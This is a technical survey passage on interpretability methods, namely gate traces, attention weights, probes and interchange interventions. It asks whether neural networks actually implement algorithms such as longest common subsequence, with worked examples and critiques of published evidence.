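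Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, tested whether transformers see too few examples of parity. They controlled exactly how often a parity state occurred in the training data. As the state became more frequent, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

For automata in general, Merrill and Sabharwal's work on depth removed a weakness in the earlier logarithmic construction, which needed different weights for each input length. In their version one set of weights works at all lengths. If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers suffice for strings of length n. By that formula, 32 layers handle 64 symbols and 80 layers handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding up.)

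Trained networks followed a similar pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal gave transformers sequences of reorderings of five objects and measured how many reorderings they could process while staying at least 95% correct. Across the best training runs for each size, doubling this number took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven reorderings. According to their fitted lines, a network with 24 layers and a width of 512 can process about 310 reorderings at this accuracy, and one with six layers and a width of 1,024 can process about 30.

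### Two algorithms for the same task

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal workings of networks trained on a similar task. They generated a million sequences, each with 100 reorderings of either three or five objects, and trained language models to give the resulting order after every step. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers. They compared the models with four candidate algorithms, including one that applies the reorderings one by one and one that composes them in groups that double in size.

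To tell these apart, Li and colleagues took two sequences that differed only in the first reordering. They ran the model on one of them and, at a chosen layer, overwrote its internal values for the first t positions with those from the other. If the answer switched, the model was still using information from those positions at that layer. In a model that composes groups of doubling size, the stretch that has to be replaced doubles with each layer, because the effect of the first reordering moves further along the sequence. A step-by-step model would need one more position per layer. Li and colleagues also trained probes for the current order of the objects, and the length of the sequences on which these succeeded grew roughly exponentially with depth.

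Some of the models fitted the doubling algorithm. The others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar doubling process to find the correct order among those left. These models had attention heads that picked out the reorderings made of an odd number of swaps. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking in any model. This is expected for sequences of 100, since composing one reordering per layer would take about a hundred layers.

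Models that used doubling alone generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than those that started with odd and even. In the models that started with odd and even, the odd-or-even part of the answer stayed correct for longer than the full order did. Li and colleagues point out that an algorithm's signature in these tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that the algorithm is present. The tests are therefore better at ruling out an algorithm than at proving that a network runs it.

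The algorithm a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, while Pythia models tended towards the doubling algorithm if they were pretrained on text and towards the odd-and-even algorithm if they weren't. First training a model to predict odd or even steered it towards the odd-and-even algorithm, which starts with that step. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned, so evidence about one trained network's algorithm may not hold for another with the same architecture and data.

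## Tracing gate values as a traceback

In Match-SRNN, the gates set how much each neighbour contributes to a cell, so one can trace a path through them much as the LCS traceback traces one through its table. The trace starts at the last cell and repeatedly moves to the left, top or diagonal neighbour with the largest gate until it reaches the border. Wan and colleagues found the same path this way as with the algorithm's traceback, and they regard this as a clear explanation of how the network matches two strings. The trace leaves out the fourth gate, z_i, because that gate weights the candidate rather than a neighbour.

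### The simulation

Wan and colleagues generated pairs of random strings from the ten letters A to J, ran the LCS program on each pair, and trained the simplified, one-number network to predict the normalised length of the LCS. They used 10,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. They don't give the length of the strings or say what they divided the LCS length by.

They show the result for one pair, ABCDE and FACGD, and report that the network's state is identical to the LCS table in every cell. They also describe the first two steps of the path. At (5,5), the last cell, the left gate is 0.9, the top gate 0.1 and the diagonal gate 0, so the path goes left to (5,4). There the diagonal gate is the largest, at 0.7. These steps fit the table only if FACGD runs down the side:

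| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The full path passes through the matches D, C and A in six steps: left, diagonal, up, diagonal, left, diagonal.

### What the printed gates imply

The last cell's left neighbour holds 3 and its top neighbour holds 2. Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, but the table has 3. The gate values may have been rounded. Gates of 0.95 and 0.05 would give 2.95, and the candidate could supply the rest through a slightly open input gate. Alternatively, the network's state may have been about 2.9, and Wan and colleagues rounded it to a whole number.

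On strings this short, such an error would be easy to miss. Suppose a network adds exactly 1 on every match, and on every mismatch weights the larger neighbour by 0.9 and the smaller by 0.1. For ABCDE and FACGD, its last cell holds 2.70, and all 25 cells round to the right number. For A and ABCDEFGH, the same network must copy a 1 across seven mismatches and ends with 0.9⁷ = 0.48, which rounds to 0 instead of 1.

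The cell at (5,4) is more revealing because all three of its neighbours hold 2, so the candidate has to raise the value to 3. The diagonal gate is 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the input gate, so the candidate must be at least 2 + 1/0.3, or about 5.3. If the input gate is 0.3, the diagonal neighbour contributes 1.4 to the cell and the candidate contributes 1.6, so more than half of the value comes from the one term that the trace leaves out.

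*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a study of transformers, argues for measuring the product of each attention weight and the size of the vector it scales, because a small weight on a large vector can matter more than a large weight on a small one. The same proposal applies to gate values.

The candidate can't be a constant either if the gates are the same on every match. With an input gate of 0.3, the three matches on the path need candidates of about 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, which is the diagonal value plus 3.3 each time. The candidate would then contain its own copy of the running count, which couldn't be detected from the gate values.

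The network's states could also be on a different scale from the table's values, because the output layer multiplies the last state by a learned constant. A network whose states were all one fifth of the table's values could fit the normalised lengths equally well, and the training objective doesn't favour whole numbers. Wan and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the states before comparing them with the table.

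### Other rules that fit the same pair

The letters A, C and D each occur once in both strings, in the same order. Counting the letters that two prefixes share therefore gives the LCS length in all 25 cells, so the example can't show whether the network takes order into account.

The simplified Match-SRNN can implement this count without selecting anything. The rule is

$$h_{ij} = h_{i,j-1} + h_{i-1,j} - h_{i-1,j-1} + m[i,j]$$

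It counts the matching cells in the rectangle above and to the left. (The left and top neighbours both include the diagonal neighbour's rectangle, so the rule subtracts it once.) For strings without repeated letters, the result is the number of shared letters. One can even fix the gates, with 0.3 on each neighbour and 0.1 on the candidate, if the candidate is

$$h'_{ij} = 7\,h_{i,j-1} + 7\,h_{i-1,j} - 13\,h_{i-1,j-1} + 10\,m[i,j]$$

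In the cell where the two C's meet, the neighbours all hold 1 and the candidate is 11, so the state is 0.9 + 1.1 = 2, as in the LCS table. The gates in this network never change, so we can't learn anything about its computation from their values.

The two rules produce different tables when one string is the reverse of the other, as with ABC and CBA. For ABCDE and EDCBA, the tables differ in 10 of the 25 cells.

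The simulation's 1,000 pairs of random test strings could have exposed a network that only counted matches. If the strings had five letters, for example, only about 9% of pairs would have no repeated letters in either string, and many of those pairs would have their shared letters in different orders. But Wan and colleagues do not report the simulation's test error. Their published evidence that the network learned the LCS is one pair of five-letter strings on which a simpler rule does equally well.

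### What a gate trace cannot settle

Some gate values have no effect on the answer. If v_k is the value that gate k admits and z′_k is the gate's score before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial z'_k} = z_k\,(v_k - h)$$

When the neighbours are equal and the input gate is closed, every v_k with nonzero weight equals h, so the derivative is zero. Training then doesn't push the gates in that cell toward any neighbour, and their values are a by-product of weights learned for other cells.

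Ties also affect the path. In all three matches, the left, top and diagonal neighbours hold the same number, so moving the 0.7 from the diagonal gate to the left gate at (5,4) would change the path but not the cell's value. The values therefore determine only the other three of the path's six steps, and for those steps the path adds little to the cell scores. If a neighbour holding 3 has weight p and a neighbour holding 2 has the remaining weight, the cell holds 2 + p, provided the candidate contributes nothing. A score near 3 then requires a gate near 1 on the larger neighbour.

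A trace can also fail when the network computes correctly. In the repaired Match-SRNN that adds inside the candidate, the diagonal gate stays closed even on a match. Where the two C's meet, the largest neighbour gate is therefore the left or upper one, and the trace misses the C even though the state is almost exactly right.

### A trace through a question and its answer

Wan and colleagues also traced a pair from Yahoo! Answers. The question is about a memory stick error on a Sony camera, and the answer suggests formatting the memory stick and asks what the error message is. The full network isn't suited to this kind of tracing, because each of its ten dimensions has its own gates and could follow a different path.

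To get a single path, Wan and colleagues used a simplified network whose gates are identical across dimensions. They plotted the dimension with the largest weight in the final score. Its values rise below and to the right of the positions where "memory", "stick" and "error" match the same words in the other text, and the path of largest gates passes through all three matches.

They don't report how well the simplified network ranks answers, so it is unclear how far the picture applies to the full network. Real text also has no correct path to compare the picture with. This example has the same weakness as the simulation. The words the two texts share ("to", "memory", "stick" and "error") appear in the same order in both, so a network that ignored order could produce a similar picture.

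Even if the gates are identical, a cell can receive information from a neighbour outside the path, because each dimension of the candidate can depend on all ten dimensions of all three neighbours.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument about attention in 2019. Attention weights, like Match-SRNN's gates, are softmax weights in a weighted average, and many papers had shown them as heatmaps over a text to explain a network's decision. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on networks that read a text with a bidirectional LSTM and then average the resulting vectors using attention. The tasks included judging movie reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions.

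"Attention is not Explanation" compared each word's attention weight with two measures of the word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word is removed. The rankings agreed only weakly. For articles about hockey and baseball, the average rank correlation between attention and gradient (1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation) was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.75.

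Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In a review that the network had confidently judged negative, most of the attention was on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01, and for this review they found a set that focused on "was" instead. They could do the same for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records that the network had classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights for these did change the output, probably because a few words are decisive.

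Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the network would never produce these weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them. A two-class classifier reduces the word vectors of a text, 179 for an average movie review, to a single number, so many combinations unsurprisingly give the same number.

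Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments. In the first, they trained networks whose attention was fixed at equal weights. On two sets of news articles, the F₁ score fell by less than 0.01, so the networks barely needed attention there and the question couldn't be settled with these datasets. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In the second, they trained eight networks from different random starting weights to see how much attention normally varies. It was stable for short movie reviews but varied a lot for records without diabetes, so the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for those records are less striking.

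For the third experiment, they trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and imposed attention weights on it from outside. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The fourth supplied a rival set of weights, by training a complete network to give nearly the same outputs as the original with attention as different as possible. The F₁ scores of the simple network were:

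| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four tasks, and the rival networks' weights were much worse on those three, so attention had learned something about which words matter. But on long movie reviews, one rival network matched the original's accuracy with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a network reaches its answer. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the network did.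 Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their alternative weights may be unlikely under the trained attention module and that gradients are not ground truth.

The claim that a network runs the LCS algorithm needs a faithful explanation, so defending attention as a plausible explanation doesn't support it. But Jain and Wallace's test would need adjusting for Match-SRNN. They expected different weights to give different outputs, which often fails to happen in a perfect LCS network. Swapping the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 at the last cell lowers its value from 2.9 to 2.1, while moving weight between neighbours with equal values has no effect. A good test would check both that the output changes when the algorithm implies it should and that it otherwise stays the same.

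Wiegreffe and Pinter's first experiment applies more directly. If the gates are fixed and the candidate is linear, the update is linear. It can count matching cells, but it can't compute the LCS recurrence, because when the left and top neighbours both exceed the diagonal by 1, the new cell should exceed it by 1, not 2. Training such a network on the same strings would show how much of the task needs gates that select.

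Later work on transformers gives further reasons not to rely on weights alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed attention heads and found that those with the highest weights were not necessarily the most important. Heads that concentrated on adjacent words were among the least important, while heads with lower average weights were essential for rare words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word they have been told to avoid. Where the pull toward the forbidden word was strongest, the share of attention on it was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it, so attention to the word didn't distinguish the two outcomes. Transformers that solve the same bracket-matching task can also have very different attention patterns.

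### A stricter test

A better test of the simulation would start by comparing the network's state at every cell with the corresponding entry in the dynamic-programming table. The state at (i,j) depends only on the first i letters of one string and the first j of the other, so it equals the final state the network would reach if those prefixes were the whole input. Comparing every cell therefore tests the network on many shorter pairs with little computation. The comparison should use unrounded values and a single scale factor chosen before looking at the test pairs, and it should report the largest error as well as the average.

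The score for the gates should allow for ties. A move is optimal in a cell if it attains the maximum in the recurrence, and any optimal move should count as right. For ABCDE and FACGD, all three moves are optimal in 10 cells and only one is in the other 15. Choosing at random would therefore be right 60% of the time on average, so it makes sense to score only the 15 cells with a single optimal move. On matches, the score should also count an open input gate as a diagonal move if the candidate contains the diagonal value. Otherwise it will penalise the correct network described above.

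*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) is a partial precedent. It covers thirty textbook algorithms, including the LCS, and records their intermediate steps as well as their answers. It excludes tasks whose output is a number, and for shortest paths it scores the chosen edges instead of the length. Where an algorithm could make an arbitrary choice, the benchmark always takes the first item. This rule works for a network trained on the recorded steps, but Match-SRNN was trained only on LCS lengths and could not have learned it, so a fair score has to accept every optimal move.

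Many evaluations still check only answers. *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) uses the same thirty algorithms but leaves out the recorded steps. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on the LCS of sequences of length 6 to 9 and scored its final answers on 100 test samples. A perfect score on 100 random samples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and the test could miss errors concentrated on unusual strings.

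The test strings should therefore include pairs chosen to separate the LCS from specific rivals. Besides counting shared letters and counting matching cells, a network might match greedily, going through the first string and pairing each letter with its next unused occurrence in the second, to the right of the previous match. The four rules predict:

| Pair | LCS | Shared letters | Matching cells | Greedy |
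|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE, FACGD | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ABCDE, EDCBA | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| EABCD, ABCDE | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| AAAAA, AAAAA | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Moving one letter from the end to the front rules out greedy matching, but reversing the strings doesn't. In their study of reorderings, Li and colleagues likewise worked out in advance what each candidate algorithm would look like in their tests.

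Longer strings would show whether small errors build up, as they do with gates of 0.9. Several training runs are also necessary, because the learned algorithm can differ between runs, as Li and colleagues found.

The one-number network can also be checked exhaustively. Its new state depends only on the three neighbours and the match indicator. In a correct table, the left and top neighbours each equal the diagonal one or exceed it by 1, so there are at most eight cases for each diagonal value, or 800 for strings of up to 100 letters. If the network's update is right in every case, and stays right when its inputs contain the small errors that earlier cells can introduce, every cell is right for every pair of strings up to that length. This would prove the claim for the trained network, which no number of traced paths can do. The full network, with ten dimensions and learned word comparisons,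 has far too many possible states to check this way.

### Plans traced in a Sokoban network

Tracing is more convincing when researchers also find the weights that produce the path and change the values along it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) does this for a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck because boxes can't be pulled. The network learned by trial and error from rewards. It has three LSTM-like layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board.

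Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels directly represent planned moves. For example, high values in a "box right" channel mark the squares from which the network will push a box right. Some channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels hold later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the second move is stored in a long-term channel until the first is over.

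They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as carrying paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To allow for the difference in number, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the share solved by 41.3%. When they rewrote the box channels to make the network choose a different move, it did so 86.3% of the time. Rewriting the channels that represent the player's movement worked 53.2% of the time, partly because these channels have no influence while the player is pushing a box.

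Such tests are necessary because a gate that looks like a natural place to search for a plan may contribute little to solving the puzzle. An LSTM's forget gate controls how much of its stored state survives, but replacing the forget gates with their average values at the start of each move reduced the share of puzzles solved by only 2.66%. Doing the same to any of the other gates left the network unable to solve any puzzles. Most of the information from earlier steps travels through the weights that connect the old hidden state to the new gates, which a plot of forget-gate values would not show.

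The weights also explain how the network builds its plans. The network updates each square's values from the squares around it using kernels, small tables of weights that are the same everywhere on the board. Some kernels extend a path by one square in a straight line, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and weaker kernels let the path turn. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so the network can build another. When two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left, which plays the same role as a sharp softmax.

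Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing mechanism by making the negative values positive. The neighbouring part of the plan then remained in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels, whose negative values also have other functions.

The network doesn't run a textbook dynamic program, though its fixed local rule for spreading values across a grid resembles one. A shortest-path program stores the distance to each square, and these channels don't. The network usually finds short paths only because they tend to connect first. To demonstrate this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built paths, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each two squares from the target, and it chose the longer one.

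The plans also fade as they grow, so the network needs adjustment for larger boards, unlike a textbook algorithm. It trained on 10-by-10 boards and can solve a certain zigzag puzzle at sizes up to 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25. On a different 40-by-40 puzzle, the plan got stuck in a loop when the multiplier was 1.4.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues identified these with an automatic method that had only partly reproduced their own labels on the first network, and they ran the interventions only on that first network, where 21 channels still have no clear meaning. They also can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. Because they worked out their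 description of the algorithm from the network itself, there is no independent table of correct values, like the one for the LCS, to use in counting the network's errors.

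## Changing internal values and comparing with the algorithm's predictions

Probes and gate traces only read a network's values, so they can't show that a value, such as the spare table in network Q, has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. A probe can read i + j without error, but only the unit holding the full sum affects the output.

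We can show this by running the network on 4, 5, 6, where the first unit holds 9, and copying that 9 into the first unit during a run on 1, 2, 3. A program that adds the first two numbers and then adds the third would give 9 + 3 = 12, but this network still gives 6. Copying an internal value from one run into another is called an interchange intervention, or swap for short. The source is the input that supplies the value, and the base is the input whose run receives it.

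Geiger and colleagues build a general method on such swaps. They treat the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and assign each variable a place in the network. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and the network and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree for every variable, base and source, the network has causal match, and the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it.

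### Swapping cells of the LCS table

The LCS table is a causal model whose variables are its 25 cells and whose rule is the recurrence. In a grid network like Match-SRNN, the natural place to look for a cell's value is the state at the same position. If ABCDE labels the rows and FACGD the columns, the two C's meet in cell (3,3).

Cell (3,3) holds 2. The pair ABCDE and FAHDE is a suitable source because its cell (3,3), which compares ABC with FAH, holds 1. When this 1 replaces the 2, the recurrence lowers all eight cells below and to the right by 1, and the answer falls from 3 to 2. The source pair also has an LCS of length 3 (ADE), so a network that outputs 2 can't have copied its answer from either run.

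Cell (2,5) compares AB with FACGD and holds 1. Only cell (3,5) uses it directly, and that cell has a 2 to its left. Setting (2,5) to 0 therefore changes no other cell, and the answer must stay at 3.

Now suppose the network merely keeps a running total of matching cells, which for these two strings gives the same 25 values. Any change to one of its cells reaches the last cell in full. The table below compares it with a network that runs the LCS program and with one that fills in an LCS table without using it:

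| Change | LCS program | Running total | Unused table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) from 2 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (2,5) from 1 to 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| (2,5) from 1 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first swap exposes the unused table, but only the second exposes the running total. However, the second swap gives cell (3,5) an upper neighbour that is smaller than its diagonal neighbour. No pair of strings produces this, so even a network that runs the program on real strings might respond oddly to it. Raising (2,5) to 2, its value for AB and FABGD, avoids the problem and still distinguishes the two networks.

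### Measuring partial agreement

Trained networks seldom agree with an algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share on which they do:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that correctly computes the logical "and" of two inputs in all four cases. With two intermediate values and 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, there are 32 possible swaps. The network fails six of them, so its accuracy on swaps is 81.25%. A training update based on one failed swap raised this to 100% without changing the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

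The score depends heavily on which swaps are included. In the earlier example of ABCDE and FACGD, lowering each cell by 1 in turn, except the last cell and the five that hold 0, gives 19 swaps. The algorithm outputs 2 when the changed cell is one of the five on the only optimal route, and 3 when it is one of the other 14. The network with the unused table always outputs 3, so it scores 14 out of 19, or 74%. The running total always gives 2, so it scores 26%.

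In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues reported success rates only for swaps that should change the output. On that measure, the unused table correctly scores 0%, but the running total scores 100%. For a dynamic program, it is better to report separate success rates for swaps that should and should not change the answer, because most cells of this table don't affect the answer, and a network that runs the program must reproduce that lack of effect too.

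One can also test the steps between cells. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the result of one swap supplies the value for the next. For example, one could put a 1 into cell (3,3), take the resulting value at (4,5), and copy it into a run on other strings.

### Finding where the values are

In a grid network that stores one number per cell, it is obvious where each cell's value is, but in most networks it is not. Geiger and colleagues had to search for the corresponding locations in BERT, a transformer language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They sampled 1,000 sentence pairs, which gave a million combinations of base and source. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. BERT's training data included labelled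 phrases, so it did not learn these relations from the final answers alone. Without the labelled phrases, its test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%.

A search through groups of neurons can miss a value that is spread across several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network for "and". Its inputs x and y are 0 or 1, and its two neurons hold those inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

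$$h_1 = x\cos 20^\circ - y\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x\sin 20^\circ + y\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying h₁ from the source should have the same effect as changing the base to (1, 1), and so give "true", if h₁ represents x. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's, and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network represents x along a direction that mixes both neurons.

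Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by gradient descent. The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the rotation, so that swaps along chosen directions produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues tried it on the equality task, which asks whether two pairs show the same relation. In the first layer of a small network, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. The best result from searching groups of neurons was 0.60. A rival algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 0.5, which is chance. (These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation.)

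A subspace can get a perfect score without holding the value it seems to hold. In BERT, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly as if it held the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". A second rotation then split the subspace into one part for each word's identity, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the result of comparing them. The same attempt on the equality network scored about 0.5, so there the subspace did hold the relation. A subspace that seems to hold an LCS cell also needs this check, since it might hold only the letters of the two prefixes.

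### Controls

DAS trains its rotation to make the swaps succeed, so some of the success may come from the rotation. Running DAS on an untrained network gives a baseline. Geiger and colleagues did this with randomly weighted networks, which perform at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise the accuracy of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there was more random structure to exploit. The baseline network therefore has to be the same size as the trained one.

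Random labels are another control. In the BERT study, Geiger and colleagues also trained each probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real labels. For LCS swaps, one could fit the rotation to a table that assigns cell values to string pairs at random. If that works nearly as well as the real table, success with the real table is little evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

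Some swaps should have no effect because the base and the source hold the same value. For example, cell (3,3) holds 2 for both the pair ABC and FAC and the pair HIJ and HIA. Copying the state from the second case into the first must leave the answer at 3. If the answer changes, the state contains something besides the count that affects later cells. Causal scrubbing relies on these swaps, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes as resampling that preserves behaviour.

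It also helps to insert several different values, because a network might give a wrong answer simply because the swap disrupted it. When 0, 1, 2 and 3 are inserted in turn at cell (3,3), the LCS program outputs 2, 2, 3 and 4, while the running total gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. There is no reason to expect a network that was merely disrupted to match either pattern.

It also matters whether the inserted values are ones the network normally produces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls swaps input-restricted if every inserted value comes from a run on a real input, even if that run included earlier swaps of the same kind. Such swaps can still create unusual combinations of values, on which two correct versions of an algorithm can disagree. For example, on a match, the LCS recurrence can either take the largest of its three options or add 1 to the diagonal value. Both versions fill every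 real table identically. But for FGA and HIA, whose LCS is A, if the 0 above the last cell is replaced with a 2 from the pair FGA and FGJ, the three-way maximum gives 2 and the other version gives 1.

Of the two repairs of Match-SRNN, the version that adds inside the candidate follows the three-way maximum, and the version with the large constant follows the diagonal. Anyone who claims that a network runs the LCS program therefore has to specify which version they mean, or use only swaps for which both versions predict the same result.

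Finally, one can try the test on networks whose algorithm is already known. Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, makes such networks by turning programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. No compiler is needed for the LCS. The repaired Match-SRNN runs the recurrence with hand-set weights, while the version with fixed gates only counts matching cells. If the test gives the same result for both, its result on a trained network is weak evidence about which algorithm that network uses.

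### When incompatible algorithms pass

A network can pass every swap for two different algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for an extensive search. They tested two ways of building "exclusive or" from simpler logic gates, and both reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. In total, they found 159 ways to place these two algorithms in the network.

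As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of such placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of placements, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to expect fewer for the LCS. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so a wrong placement has few chances to fail. An LCS table has many cells, each with several possible values, and the strings allow an enormous number of swaps. But more than one placement may still remain, and nobody can try them all in a large network.

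Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for example, describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply is good for someone who wants to steer a network, but less useful to someone who claims that a network runs one particular dynamic program, because that claim rules out the alternatives. For such claims, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give causal evidence for anything it leaves out.

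### When the map does the work

A more basic objection is that unrestricted one-to-one maps can match any network to any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves this for networks that solve the algorithm's task, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that every layer keeps all the information in the input and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output. The inputs must also be countable, and the network's layers must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

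The LCS illustrates the idea behind the proof. If a layer keeps all the information about the two strings, a sufficiently complicated map can decode them, compute a cell of the table and output its value as one coordinate. When someone changes that coordinate, the inverse map can turn the change into internal values that make the network output whatever the algorithm predicts. This can happen even if the network tries every subsequence and never computes the cell.

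In practice, interchange accuracy with flexible nonlinear maps exceeded 80% on an untrained network for the equality task. It reached 100% on untrained language models for a task that requires completing a sentence with the right one of two names, even though these models couldn't do the task at all. But the maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences, so they had partly memorised their training data.

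Linear maps were more discriminating. In a language model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's did. The paper recommends linear maps when we have independent reason to think the network stores the relevant values linearly, but it gives no general rule for balancing a map's complexity against its accuracy.

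Even so, linear maps can mislead, as in the example where gender seemed to control verb number. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with the carry in two-digit addition, about the smallest recurrence there is. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 has none, so copying the second sum's carry value into the first should change the first answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations alone couldn't locate the carry, but adding a linear transformation of two dimensions made the swaps largely succeed.

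Further tests suggest that the map had not found the real carry. When Sutter and colleagues removed those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. But the same kind of map could use the difference between sums with and without a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. A real carry never does this. The map had combined a direction that separates the two kinds of sum with an unrelated direction that changes the answer.

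Researchers disagree about when such a connection makes a result invalid. Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is misleading if it works by activating a normally dormant direction. Wu and colleagues replied that faithful representations can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using these directions is not a fault in itself. Sutter and colleagues instead object to combining two directions that are causally unrelated when the network runs normally.

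### Restricting the map

The structure of a dynamic program restricts the map. In a grid network, each of the program's cells maps to the network's cell at the same position, so no search for a location is needed. The recurrence and the network's weights are the same at every position, so one map should work for every cell. For the Match-SRNN with a one-number state, only a scale factor remains to be fitted, and a single pair of five-letter strings already provides 19 swaps. In the full network, whose state has ten dimensions, specifying a direction takes nine numbers. If the same direction works at every cell and for hundreds of string pairs, overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

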